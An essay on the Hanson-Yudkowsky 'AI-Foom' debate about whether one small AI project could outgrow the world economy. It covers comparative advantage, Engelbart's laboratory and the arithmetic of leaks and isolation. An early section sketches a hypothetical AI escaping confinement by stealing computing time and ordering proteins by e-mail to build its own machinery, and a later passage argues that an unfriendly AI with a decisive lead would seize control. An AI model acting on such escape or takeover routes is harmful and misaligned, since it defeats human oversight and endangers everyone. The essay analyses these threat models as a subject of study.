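# Whether a small team's AI could outgrow the world economy without trade

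## The question and the terms of the debate

In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began arguing about who would gain when machines take over most of the world's thinking. Yudkowsky thought that one small project could outgrow everyone else, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought that the gains would spread through an economy of many firms and laboratories that buy from one another and copy one another's ideas. In this debate, growth is called *local* when a single project outgrows the rest and *global* when many actors speed up together by sharing and trading.

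Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and resumed the argument in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the in-person debate. "Foom" is their word for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

### The basement and the island

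At Jane Street, Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had borrowed. In this scenario, a programming team much like the AI teams of the time has some deep new insights. It combines them with other scientists' published work and, after a while in its basement, builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The improved AI is better at improving AI, so the process repeats. The mathematician I. J. Good had named this loop the intelligence explosion.

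Yudkowsky also sketched how such an AI might escape its confinement. It reads whatever it can use on the Internet and buys or steals time on large computing clusters. After working out how proteins fold, it e-mails a DNA sequence to a company that ships back the finished proteins within seventy-two hours, and it uses them to start building its own machinery.

Hanson compared this with Captain Nemo of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, who sits on an island with a few helpers and invents the submarine, undersea cities and nuclear weapons. He said this makes wonderful fiction but doesn't happen. Real innovation, he argued, comes in many small pieces from many places, and an AI in a basement would have to outcompete the rest of the world while it was still in the basement. Yudkowsky answered with a real example, that humans beat all the other species. Hanson replied that other species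 could not copy humans or share in what humans learned, whereas rival laboratories can copy and learn from each other.

In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1999) described the usual fear as one of a small laboratory taking over, and found it hard to take seriously. His correspondent guessed that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory.

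According to *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), the Jane Street audience voted on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. Hanson told the audience that when farming spread, the original farmers split the gains about evenly with the locals who copied or intermarried with them. He said the pioneers of industry in Edinburgh and northern Europe got some advantage, but they needed a large economy around them and other people could imitate what they did. A listener could therefore support the motion while expecting something well short of a takeover.

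Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it. Yudkowsky's side had lost thirteen votes and Hanson's had lost seven, so Hanson won by one vote. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson said he won because contrarians usually win such debates.

### Three claims that run together

The basement story contains three claims: machines may become far more able than people (capability), growth may become very fast (speed), and one project may get all the gain (locality). Hanson grants the first two. When someone in the audience asked whether a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the world, Hanson had no doubt that it could. Yudkowsky held up a mobile phone and asked whether an object that size could do it, and Hanson said, "Probably." Hanson also thought it quite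 likely that the world economy would grow much faster as machines did more of its mental work.

He disputes only how likely locality is. He opened by saying that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the possibility.

Hanson gave an example from the floor of how capability and speed can occur without locality. If somebody released a one percent improvement every day and everybody else adopted it, all the machines in the world would be nearly 38 times better after a year, and nobody would be ahead.

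Yudkowsky did not think the claims could be separated so cleanly. If a program could generate knowledge a million times faster than people do, a laboratory would need only a short head start with it, and it becomes much more credible that a team in one basement could beat the world. He complained that Hanson kept switching between saying that no such gap in ability exists and saying that it exists but many teams will cross it together. The complaint has some merit, because anyone who grants a million-fold speedup has granted most of what makes small leads dangerous.

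Hanson replied that rival teams would also have fast chips and editable code, so those advantages cancel out. The scenario requires an advantage over the other AI projects, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* he described how large it must be. The leading AI must find new insights more efficiently than all the other research teams combined, even though those teams share their results. It must then learn fast enough to go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within a few weeks. Both men thought the chance of this depended heavily on whether a mind's power comes from its general design or from the many particular things it knows.

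### Where Hanson would expect the first mover to win

Hanson did describe one route to something like Yudkowsky's outcome, through whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a computer model of it. A model that is almost right is useless, but once somebody makes the last correction, the emulation works as well as the person it came from and knows everything that person knew. Hanson compared it to a signal from aliens that is pure noise until somebody cracks the code. If computing is very cheap when the first group succeeds, that group can run a great many copies, very fast, while its competitors still have nothing that works.

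The outcome depends on whether computing, scanning or the modelling of brain cells is the last technology to be ready. If computing is last, emulations start out expensive and replace human workers gradually as prices fall. If scanning is last, everyone can see emulations coming, and a large consortium can pool money for the final scan. It is more troubling if modelling is last, because nobody can tell when that work will be done. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if a group made the last modelling breakthrough when running an emulation cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it saw fit. He thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be that cheap by then.

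Hanson accepted that a sharp technical threshold together with cheap hardware would favour the first mover. The threshold would leave rivals without the half-working products they normally learn from, and cheap hardware would let the winner copy its AI immediately. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence in general has such a threshold. He compared it to dialling a phone number, where getting ninety percent of the digits right does not partly connect you. Hanson doubted that the comparison applied to minds.

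The basement scenario has far fewer defenders now than it had in 2011. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends it but reports that most AI safety researchers regard it as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. Byrnes's version meets both of Hanson's conditions. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, built on the principles of the human brain and unrelated to today's language models, that will look irrelevant until shortly before it is superintelligent. Going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and training a human-level system might take about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card.

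All of this depends on a learning method that nobody has yet found, though Byrnes thinks one exists because brains use one. Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in highly lucrative technologies. Cheap hardware would help the first team's competitors too. Byrnes estimates that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system from scratch, so the first team would keep its lead only for about as long as it kept the method secret.

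### What comparative advantage proves

Hanson's scepticism about islands and basements comes from economics. People who specialize get good at their work and buy everything else, which makes the world far richer than it would be if every household were self-sufficient. Living and growing only on what one makes and discovers oneself is called *autarky*, and Hanson had argued in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", that futurists habitually overrate it.

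David Ricardo showed in 1817, with the example of English cloth and Portuguese wine, that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. His principle of *comparative advantage* holds that this is possible if the parties differ in how much of one good each must give up to make another. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gave a worked example with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

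| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and in the example they settle on two. Freedonia bakes 60 buns, makes 15 hot dogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 hot dogs from Sylvania, which makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Each country ends up with its 30 buns and 30 hot dogs for less work than making them all itself.

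Two parties can both gain from trade however large the gap in their abilities. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. If the person swaps one video for two hamburgers, the person uses half the energy needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video that it would have needed 20 to make.

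The principle proves only that both can gain from trade, not that both grow at the same rate. Suppose that Freedonia becomes a hundred times larger and Sylvania stays as it was. Freedonia now needs 2,600 hours to feed itself alone, and the same exchange of buns for hot dogs still saves it one hour. Sylvania still saves five hours out of fifty. Both are better off for trading at every step, even as Sylvania becomes tiny compared with Freedonia. Trade is compatible with one party outgrowing the other without limit, so anyone arguing that an AI project could not outgrow the world needs some further reason.

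It also does not follow that a much stronger party will choose to trade. Yudkowsky was already impatient with this use of Ricardo in 2011, when he remarked that the same kind of economic logic seems to rule out unemployment and war. In his 2024 essay, he explains that the arithmetic compares trading with leaving each other alone, and assumes that both parties go on existing. When cars replaced horses, a horse's work was not always worth the hay it needed to live. When Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land.

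A commenter in the forum discussion *why comparative advantage does not help horses* argued more bluntly that a superintelligence that can use force does not need to trade. Another replied that what matters is what the superintelligence gives up by diverting its efforts. That is fair, since conquest also means giving something up, but Ricardo's example leaves this out, so it cannot settle whether force would be worthwhile. The comparison with horses concerns what a project does once it is overwhelmingly strong. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about a separate question, which is how a basement team becomes that strong in the first place.

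### Goods, ideas and taking without giving back

Hanson's case rests less on goods such as hot dogs than on ideas. Unlike a hot dog, which the seller no longer has after shipping it abroad, an idea can be used in many places at once, and its inventor often gets nothing for it. Ideas spread, a process called *diffusion*, when people publish them, employees change jobs, rivals take products apart, or someone reveals too much or steals them.

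Yudkowsky's basement team reads what the world publishes but releases nothing. He told the Jane Street audience, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When a questioner asked whether the team would really let nothing out until it had the thing that takes over the world, Yudkowsky answered, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement."

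Hanson thought this one-way arrangement would be hard to sustain. In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he points to software companies that settle in Silicon Valley even though they know departing employees will carry secrets out, because new employees bring in other companies' secrets. A firm that seals itself off to stop its own leaks also loses the secrets it would gain from others. Yudkowsky countered that secrecy works for organizations that will devote the resources to it, such as the National Security Agency. He added that he knew of no industry in which a few firms share discoveries among themselves and exclude anyone who doesn't contribute.

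Each of them is right about a different kind of knowledge. A secretive team can still read and use published work. But it will learn less of the practical know-how that people haven't written down, because others will share less with a team that never lets its own people talk.

Taking resources is different from trading or learning. An AI that breaks into a computing cluster gets a physical resource without paying for it, and the owner loses the use of the machines. But the AI still depends, as much as a paying customer would, on chips that other people designed and electricity that other people generate. The proteins that Yudkowsky's AI orders by e-mail are an ordinary purchase. By Captain Nemo's standards, then, this AI starts out heavily dependent on everyone else, and Yudkowsky claims it could outgrow that dependence before anyone reacted.

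### Three technological landscapes

In late November 2008 Hanson published a post called "Total Tech Wars", which became chapter 27 of the debate book. He argued that people can turn almost any new technology into a war simply by expecting each other to treat it as one, and he pleaded with them not to. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the outcome might depend on the technology itself, whatever people expected, and he described three possible situations.

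Where progress is smooth, nobody can dominate, even if the participants share nothing. Where it is steep, the outcome depends on sharing. If the participants keep their advances to themselves, one participant's advances compound until it dominates the rest. If they pool their advances, even the leader contributes only a small fraction of the progress and cannot break away. Progress may also have cliffs, meaning that it comes in sudden jumps or is naturally hard to pass on. In that case, even if the participants have shared everything up to a certain date, whoever makes the next discovery has at least the option of taking over the world. A participant may also leave the sharing pact, keep following what the others publish, and add private advantages of its own.

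Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology, meaning manufacture with atomic precision, "probably" on the steep ground, and contended that AI belongs among the cliffs. Hanson's self-fulfilling fears can do damage only on steep ground, since on smooth ground no amount of mistrust will produce a winner. Where there are cliffs, a general willingness to share does not remove the danger.

Yudkowsky also asked Hanson to consider an AI that cares nothing for people and has just gained a decisive lead. If sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 to it, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, he argued, it would surely take over. Hanson answered that an AI defined as seeing itself in a total war would fight, but that Yudkowsky had yet to define "unfriendly". The example uses invented payoffs and assumes that the AI has an opportunity to take over that is sure to succeed, which is what a cliff is supposed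 to provide.

Hanson mainly replied by asking for evidence specific to AI. If anything can look winner-take-all to people who expect it to, he argued, then the fact that AI looks that way proves nothing, and anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than any technology humans have ever seen needs "a damn good additional argument". He allowed that the shape of the landscape might supply one, but he had not seen it yet, and in that comment Yudkowsky had only said where he thought AI belonged. In 2013, Hanson added a rough base rate. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the growth rate has jumped suddenly and permanently only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more influence, and he wanted a reason to expect it to produce a fourth jump.

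Yudkowsky distrusted that way of reasoning. He called it "reference class tennis", meaning that each side offers its favourite analogy and nobody examines how the thing in question would work.

We can check some of this against projects that got ahead or tried to. The first question is what the project made itself, including discoveries as well as machines and materials, because a team that produces only a small share of the progress it relies on cannot do without the rest. The second is what it took from outside and whether it bought, read, hired or stole it, since a project may look self-sufficient only because it didn't pay for what it took.

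The remaining question is how long the AI's lead lasted. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed at Jane Street that, other speeds being equal, a faster climb to superhuman ability makes local growth more likely. Hanson added that a lead has to be measured against the pace of everything around it. A one-year lead is worth three percent in an economy that grows by three percent a year, but a factor of 4,096 in one that doubles every month. In 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined a state that was one day ahead in running researchers on computer chips. Within a couple of hours, its researchers were working at a million times human speed, fast enough to do some 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

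## One firm: Engelbart's laboratory and the self-improving tool company

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a company rather than an AI. Some firms make tools for making other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together. A better tool A helps engineers improve B, which helps them improve C, which helps them improve A again. In the first of the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and described a company called UberTool, which believes it has found a set of tools that will improve one another extremely quickly. UberTool plans to spend millions on repeating this cycle, and to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers.

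With a prize that size, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what could convince anyone that UberTool had even that chance. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains or industry. He would also distrust an UberTool whose managers talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't talk that way.

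UberTool is Yudkowsky's basement team without the AI, a small, closed group that works on the things that make it productive. The next day Hanson named the person he thought had come closest to trying it, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his group might take over the world. But Engelbart saw before almost anyone else that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team on that plan for more than a decade.

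### What the group built

In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant helping people understand and solve problems otherwise too complex for them. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, explain that he expected people and machines to change together. His group would therefore build a tool, use it in its own work, and refine it, a method he called bootstrapping. The group's main product was NLS, the "on-line system", which let people write, link and edit text on a screen. Engelbart, English and Evans (1969), in *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques*, gave the example of a programmer using NLS to write a better NLS, then using that version to write the next.

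Engelbart took years to find funding. *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* presents a memoir in which he recalls that one agency turned him down in about 1961 on the grounds that Palo Alto was so far from the centres of computer expertise that he would never find the programmers. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to support him in 1963. The first year went badly, and an unexpected offer from NASA saved the project. The Air Force, whose small grant had paid for part of Engelbart's time from 1959, later also helped fund the group. A two-year contract from April 1968 was worth $1,515,222. In early 1969 the group had 19 staff, with plans for 29, and six display terminals that shared one computer.

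Around 1964 the group tested ways of pointing at things on a screen. Engelbart tried a lever moved with the knee and a device that followed the user's nose, but people got cramp. The mouse was consistently faster and more accurate than the other devices, and when the group left several devices attached to the workstation, everyone chose the mouse.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. For ninety minutes he worked on stage with a computer about thirty miles away, linked documents, and shared his screen with a colleague in Menlo Park whose face appeared beside the text. Irby, who was in the audience, turned up at the laboratory the next week. The personnel department had no openings, so Irby sat there until somebody came down and offered him a job. Engelbart was sure that everyone would now start working this way, but he wrote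 that "it didn't happen."

Engelbart had taken a great deal from outside his laboratory. His group designed its own display system but bought the computers that ran it. *ARPA Does Windows* (Fong 2001) traces his ideas to outside sources too. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the US president's science adviser, had imagined a desk that held a whole library, with trails from one document to another. J. C. R. Licklider, who gave Engelbart his first ARPA money, had called for a close partnership between people and computers. Ivan Sutherland had written a program in 1962 that let people draw on a screen with a light pen. Nobody has measured the group's contribution to its own progress, but it was plainly a small part.

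There is some evidence that bootstrapping helped. When the group moved NLS to a new computer around 1970, its programmers wrote the new code in the old NLS and sent it over ARPA's computer network to a machine at the University of Utah for testing. Engelbart thought they finished remarkably quickly, and he credited partly NLS and partly the network, which other people had mostly built. This evidence is limited to one job and relies on his own estimate.

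### How it lost its people, and where the ideas went

Several of the most experienced people in Engelbart's group left in 1970 and 1971 for the new Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Others replaced them, and by Engelbart's count the staff reached about 45 in 1976. Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team then dispersed, which simplifies the history and places these events a little too early.

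By then the group had partly caused its own troubles. According to Bardini and Friedewald, Engelbart divided the whole staff into four discussion groups in 1972 and required them to meet for at least two hours a week. Members used the meetings to complain that the laboratory had no clear goals and that "Doug goes off in a corner and hatches ideas". Some turned to a commercial self-help course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee.

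In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the Network Information Center, a library and help desk for users of ARPA's network, hoping to win them over to NLS. Most of them wanted only a library and preferred simpler e-mail programs. Richard Watson, one of his managers, wrote in 1973 that the group had often seen the network's needs in terms of NLS and so had sometimes failed to meet them.

ARPA stopped paying in 1974 according to Bardini and Friedewald, and in 1975 according to Fong. Engelbart remembered some support lasting until 1977, but said that from 1974 it increasingly funded goals that other people had set. In 1977 the institute sold the project to Tymshare, a computer services company. According to the encyclopedia article *Augmentation Research Center*, twenty members of the group, including Engelbart, went with it.

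Engelbart's ideas were much more successful than his laboratory. About a dozen of his people ended up at Xerox PARC, where his chief engineer, Bill English, had gone with an offer to reproduce NLS "or something like it". In 1973 PARC completed the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse and windows. Steve Jobs of Apple saw it in 1979, and Bill Gates of Microsoft in 1980. Apple released the Macintosh in 1984 and Microsoft released Windows a year later, both with the help of people hired from PARC. In the early 1990s Engelbart was working from two offices lent to him by Logitech, which made computer mice.

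Engelbart's lead lasted about five years, counting from the demonstration to the Alto, and his own former staff helped to end it. His laboratory is a poor test of UberTool's plan for secrecy, since he worked on public money and showed his best ideas to anyone who would watch. Bad management and an impatient sponsor could also have ruined a group whose tools really were improving each other quickly. The laboratory is a better test of whether a head start on exceptionally useful tools lets a small team pull far ahead. The answer is fairly clearly no, because the group did not speed up in any way that outsiders noticed during the years when it had the best such tools in the world.

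### Small insights and hidden work

Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart.

The steps from NLS to the Macintosh support him. Fong describes how Chuck Thacker at PARC championed a screen that could show any picture or typeface rather than a fixed set of characters. Alan Kay led the work that let windows overlap, and Larry Tesler wrote a word processor that let people select text with the mouse and then choose "cut" or "paste". Apple's engineers added pull-down menus and icons that opened with a double click. None of these changes was a great discovery, but together they turned a system for trained specialists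 into one that an office worker could use. Engelbart's group had mostly tested its tools on its own members, who were happy to spend hours learning to type chords on a five-finger keypad.

Yudkowsky offered a different explanation. He argued that most of the work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe in themselves, and that Engelbart could only help with the parts they can. Cutting and pasting is easier than retyping a page, but if Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a tool that he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them 2 percent more productive, because it does nothing for whatever produces good sentences and arguments. The same limit applies to inventing better computer tools. Yudkowsky admitted that he was relying on a single paper by Engelbart and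 inferring much that it didn't state.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only ten percent more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky thought the size of the gain mattered less than whether it led to further gains. He compared Engelbart's tools to an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If programmers run the compiler on its own code, it may become 50 percent faster. Running it again makes it no faster, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements.

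The two explanations are compatible, and both seem partly right. If most insight has to come from human brains, and a tool can't do much for any one brain, then progress depends on having many brains, and most of them will always work outside any one firm. Yudkowsky accepted this for ordinary firms. He wrote that a firm with a thousand times as many brains outside it won't beat the world with a 50 percent productivity boost that leads to another 10 percent and then another 1 percent. Multiplied together, those gains make the firm about 1.67 times as productive as before, which isn't enough to pull far ahead, whether it gives the boost to its own people or sells it to everybody.

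Investors would not necessarily make up the difference either. Yudkowsky pointed to Warren Buffett, whose company had earned higher returns than the economy for decades. Other people did not hand Buffett hundreds of billions of dollars even after his record was long enough to rule out luck, and his company grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits.

### The arithmetic of living on other people's progress

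Yudkowsky also calculated that if a firm creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own research raises its overall progress by 0.5 percent.

To see where this comes from, call the fraction of its progress that a firm produces itself its *self-supplied share*, *s*. Call the number of times faster its own research runs, because of an advantage it keeps to itself, its *private multiplier*, *m*. If the firm's total progress used to run at a pace of 1, its own research contributed *s* and the outside world contributed the remaining 1 − *s*. The advantage speeds up only the firm's own part, so the new pace is

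*s*·*m* + (1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.01 and *m* at 1.5, this comes to 0.015 + 0.99, or 1.005, a gain of 0.5 percent that nobody would notice. Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their own scientists that reduce what they can do by more than 10 percent.

The same formula gives the advantage a firm would need for a noticeable change, such as doubling its overall pace. A firm that supplies 1 percent of its own progress would have to make its research 101 times faster, while one that supplies half would have to make it three times faster.

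Yudkowsky's figures stop at the half percent. The rest of the arithmetic here is an illustration with invented inputs, and it starts with a firm that closes itself off completely, as UberTool might if it had to make every discovery itself. What matters then is the firm's *share of world innovation*, *w*, meaning the fraction of all the world's new useful knowledge that it produces. The rest of the world produces 1 − *w* and shares it. The firm alone produces *m*·*w*, so it keeps pace only if

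*m* = (1 − *w*)/*w*.

A firm that keeps reading what others publish but publishes nothing itself is in a much better position. It has everyone else's new ideas plus its own, so it always moves a little faster than the rest. The table shows both cases.

| Share of world innovation | Speed-up needed to match the rest in isolation | How much faster than the rest it moves if it keeps reading, with a threefold speed-up |
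|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99 times | 3% |
| 10% | 9 times | 33% |

Isolation is ruinous for a small firm, and keeping its own ideas secret while still using outside ones gains it very little. But for a firm that produces a tenth of the world's innovation, taking in ideas without sharing its own and a threefold speed-up already make a serious difference.

We can guess roughly how much faster Engelbart's group would have had to work to keep up with the rest of computing on its own. Fong reports that ARPA's computing office began with $7 million a year in 1962 and that its budget more than quadrupled over the next eight years. Engelbart's 1968 contract was worth about $760,000 a year, less than 3 percent of that larger budget. If insight were proportional to funding, and if ARPA had paid for all the world's computer research, the group would have had to work about 36 times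 faster. Counting the group's other contracts would lower that figure, but counting the computer research that ARPA didn't fund would raise it. Engelbart's best evidence of a speed-up was one programming job that went well.

These sums assume constant returns, meaning that a team that works *m* times faster makes *m* times as much progress. If progress rose only with the square root of research effort, the isolated firm with 1 percent of world innovation would need 9,801 times its old effort instead of 99. The sums also assume that ideas add up, so that a firm that misses 5 percent of the world's new ideas loses 5 percent of its progress. Sometimes missing one idea does much more damage. NLS would have been useless without a computer that several people could share, which Engelbart's group didn't invent. But one discovery can also be worth more than thousands of others, and a firm that made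 it would be far stronger than its share of research suggests. Yudkowsky expected AI to work this way.

### How leaks limit a lead

The arithmetic so far assumes that a firm can keep its discoveries to itself forever. Four days after introducing UberTool, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. In the version he and Yudkowsky reprint, the lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. It is smaller when firms need inputs from one another, and when they can learn about one another's work and copy the best of it. Hanson thought that the winners in farming and industry had smaller leads than the winners in earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list.

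Suppose a firm does research at three times its old speed, and everything it discovers leaks out after six months. In the first six months it does eighteen months' worth of work at its old pace, and nobody else has any of it. Each month after that, it does another three months' worth, while three months' worth of its earlier work leaks out, so its lead stays at eighteen months of old-pace work. In general, if a firm works at *m* times its old speed and its discoveries leak after *T* months, its lead settles at *m*·*T* months of old-pace work.

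The firm's lead grows further only if the leak slows down or *m* keeps rising. If the firm's speed-up doubled every six months, from 3 to 6 to 12, its lead would grow from 18 months to 36 and then to 72. A constant advantage gives a firm a fixed lead, however long the advantage lasts, which is why Yudkowsky cared so much about whether gains lead to further gains.

The eighteen months of progress are counted at the firm's own earlier pace. If the firm used to produce 1 percent of the world's innovation, the rest of the world produces those eighteen months' worth of work in about five and a half days. A threefold speed-up kept secret for six months gives a firm a worrying lead only if the firm does a large part of the research in its field.

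All this assumes that the firm's findings leak but the tool behind its speed-up does not. If the tool leaks too, the others soon work three times faster as well, and the firm's private multiplier falls back to 1. This is roughly what happened to Engelbart, whose tools spread when the people who knew how to make them left his laboratory. But a rival who has seen a demonstration can still have most of the work to do. Engelbart's ideas were public from 1968, and PARC, founded in 1970, still needed about three years and some of his former staff to build the Alto.

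### If the tool could replace the outsiders

The formula treats *s* as fixed, which is close enough for most tools. A very large private multiplier would raise *s*, because the firm's own research would come to outweigh what it took from outside. If *s* starts at 1 percent and *m* is 100, the firm would end up producing about half of its own progress. But if most of the work of invention is human thinking, a better text editor will never bring *m* close to 100.

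An AI might also raise *s* by doing the work that outsiders now do. Yudkowsky made this exception in the same post that explained Engelbart's failure. If UberTool "was itself a mind", he wrote, and could automate more and more of the intellectual labour that the outside world performs, "it would be a different story". The 50 percent boost gave the firm half a percent when it supplied 1 percent of its own progress. The same boost would give it 25 percent if it supplied half, and 45 percent if it supplied nine tenths. More of each gain would also go into the work that produces the next one. Yudkowsky compared the ordinary firm to a pile of uranium in which only 1 percent of the atoms that supply the neutrons can take part in the chain reaction. An AI that replaced outside engineers would raise that percentage.

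Hanson asked what made this more reasonable than UberTool. Yudkowsky had proposed adding "recursivity" to the list of conditions, meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more. He thought recursivity, together with the way early wins help a competitor win again, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their early wins than human teams with good tools would.

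Yudkowsky's exception follows from the arithmetic, but it requires the AI to replace a great many kinds of specialist, including hardware designers as well as programmers, before they or their employers get the same AI. If the benefits of separate ideas add together, an AI that can do nine tenths of the outside work removes nine tenths of its owner's dependence on outsiders. But if the last tenth includes something the rest can't work without, the owner still has to wait for other people to supply it.

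## Cities and nations: what isolation costs

A firm that automated 90% of the work outsiders do for it would still need them for the other 10%. A city or nation contains many more trades than a firm, so isolation should harm it less. A few nations have tried closing themselves off, and economists have estimated what it cost them.

### Hanson's case against autarky

*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) begins with examples of self-sufficiency in biology. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and a human body needs little from outside except water, air, food and some warmth. Early humans lived in tribes of a few tens of people. Members divided the work among themselves, but the tribe could get by alone, and most people still lived in such groups until a few centuries ago.

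People in towns then took up specialized trades. Towns specialized too, trading first with their own regions and later with the whole world. A product sold in one place may now consist of parts from several others, made with materials from elsewhere. Hanson argued that specialization saves far more than all this transport costs, partly because specialists who work near each other are much better at improving what they do.

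He thought growth depends on the rest of the world in the same way. For example, computer chips get harder to design as they get smaller, but a richer world can afford to spend more on designing them. He wrote that when regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

Human minds evolved in tribes, and Hanson suspected that most people have never come to terms with how much they now depend on others. They readily support trade restrictions, and they imagine a future that looks something like a self-sufficient tribe. His examples included space colonies, which would have to make almost everything themselves because shipping costs so much. Such colonies would be easier to found under the sea or in Antarctica, but hardly anybody wants to do that.

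Another of Hanson's examples was the "local singularity", in which a small country or a large company makes a sudden advance and grows until it takes over everything. This would need a technology with two unusual properties. Progress in it would have to depend only on earlier progress in the same field, which a small group could keep producing at will, and great progress in that field alone would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that no such technology had yet appeared.

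A bias may explain why people believe in self-sufficient AI projects, but that doesn't prove them wrong. Hanson accepted that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, but he thought the important question was whether people would choose it once they saw what they would have to give up. Many people dream of leaving society to live on a tropical island, but very few do it. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, which are still far ahead.

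This is a good argument about people who want to live comfortably, but a project that wanted to get ahead of everyone else might accept a great deal of hardship if isolation let it keep its discoveries. It might not need to isolate itself fully. When Hanson reposted parts of the essay in 2008, a commenter objected that the real worry was a company like Google, which takes from the rest of the world and keeps some of what it builds to itself. Such a company gives up only the money it could have made by selling its private tools. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how much the project would lose, which Hanson's essay does not estimate.

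### New York and Silicon Valley

At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because it has so many things in it. He asked the audience to imagine someone listing New York's design faults, such as roads and subways in the wrong places, and then building a better-planned city in the desert. He predicted that few people would move there, since a city is good mostly because lots of people are there doing lots of specific things. New York can grow larger because it is already large.

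In the debate, this contrast is between *architecture*, the general design of a mind, and *content*, the mass of particular knowledge and skills it holds. Hanson thought content mattered much more. He expected an AI with a brilliant design but little knowledge to be like the new city in the desert, staying far behind unless it could somehow inherit what people already know.

Yudkowsky replied that people underrate brain architecture because everyone they have ever met has the same kind of brain. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, in different proportions, yet they don't outperform humans in any branch of science. In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson answered that if somebody improved the design of a group of humans and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because it has built up so much since humans first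 had language.

That is probably true of people in a forest without books. But Yudkowsky's AI would take what it could use from the Internet, so it would be more like a clever newcomer to New York than the founder of a city in the desert.

Hanson similarly argued that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people contribute to it. Yudkowsky said he suspected that Jane Street, their host, used a proprietary language, but an audience member corrected him, saying it was only esoteric. Hanson acknowledged a trade-off, since a private tool can fit its owner's needs exactly but fewer people will help improve it.

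Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what to call the leaking of secrets between companies in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky said it wasn't trade, since no company offers an innovation in return for another. He called it a commons and "a lesser form of publication". Hanson thought the label made no difference, because the companies there still exchange more with their neighbours than with the rest of the world, which gives such places their big advantage. But the label matters to a secretive team, because a commons is open to anyone who can afford to hire there, even a team that partners in a deliberate exchange would shut out for giving nothing back.

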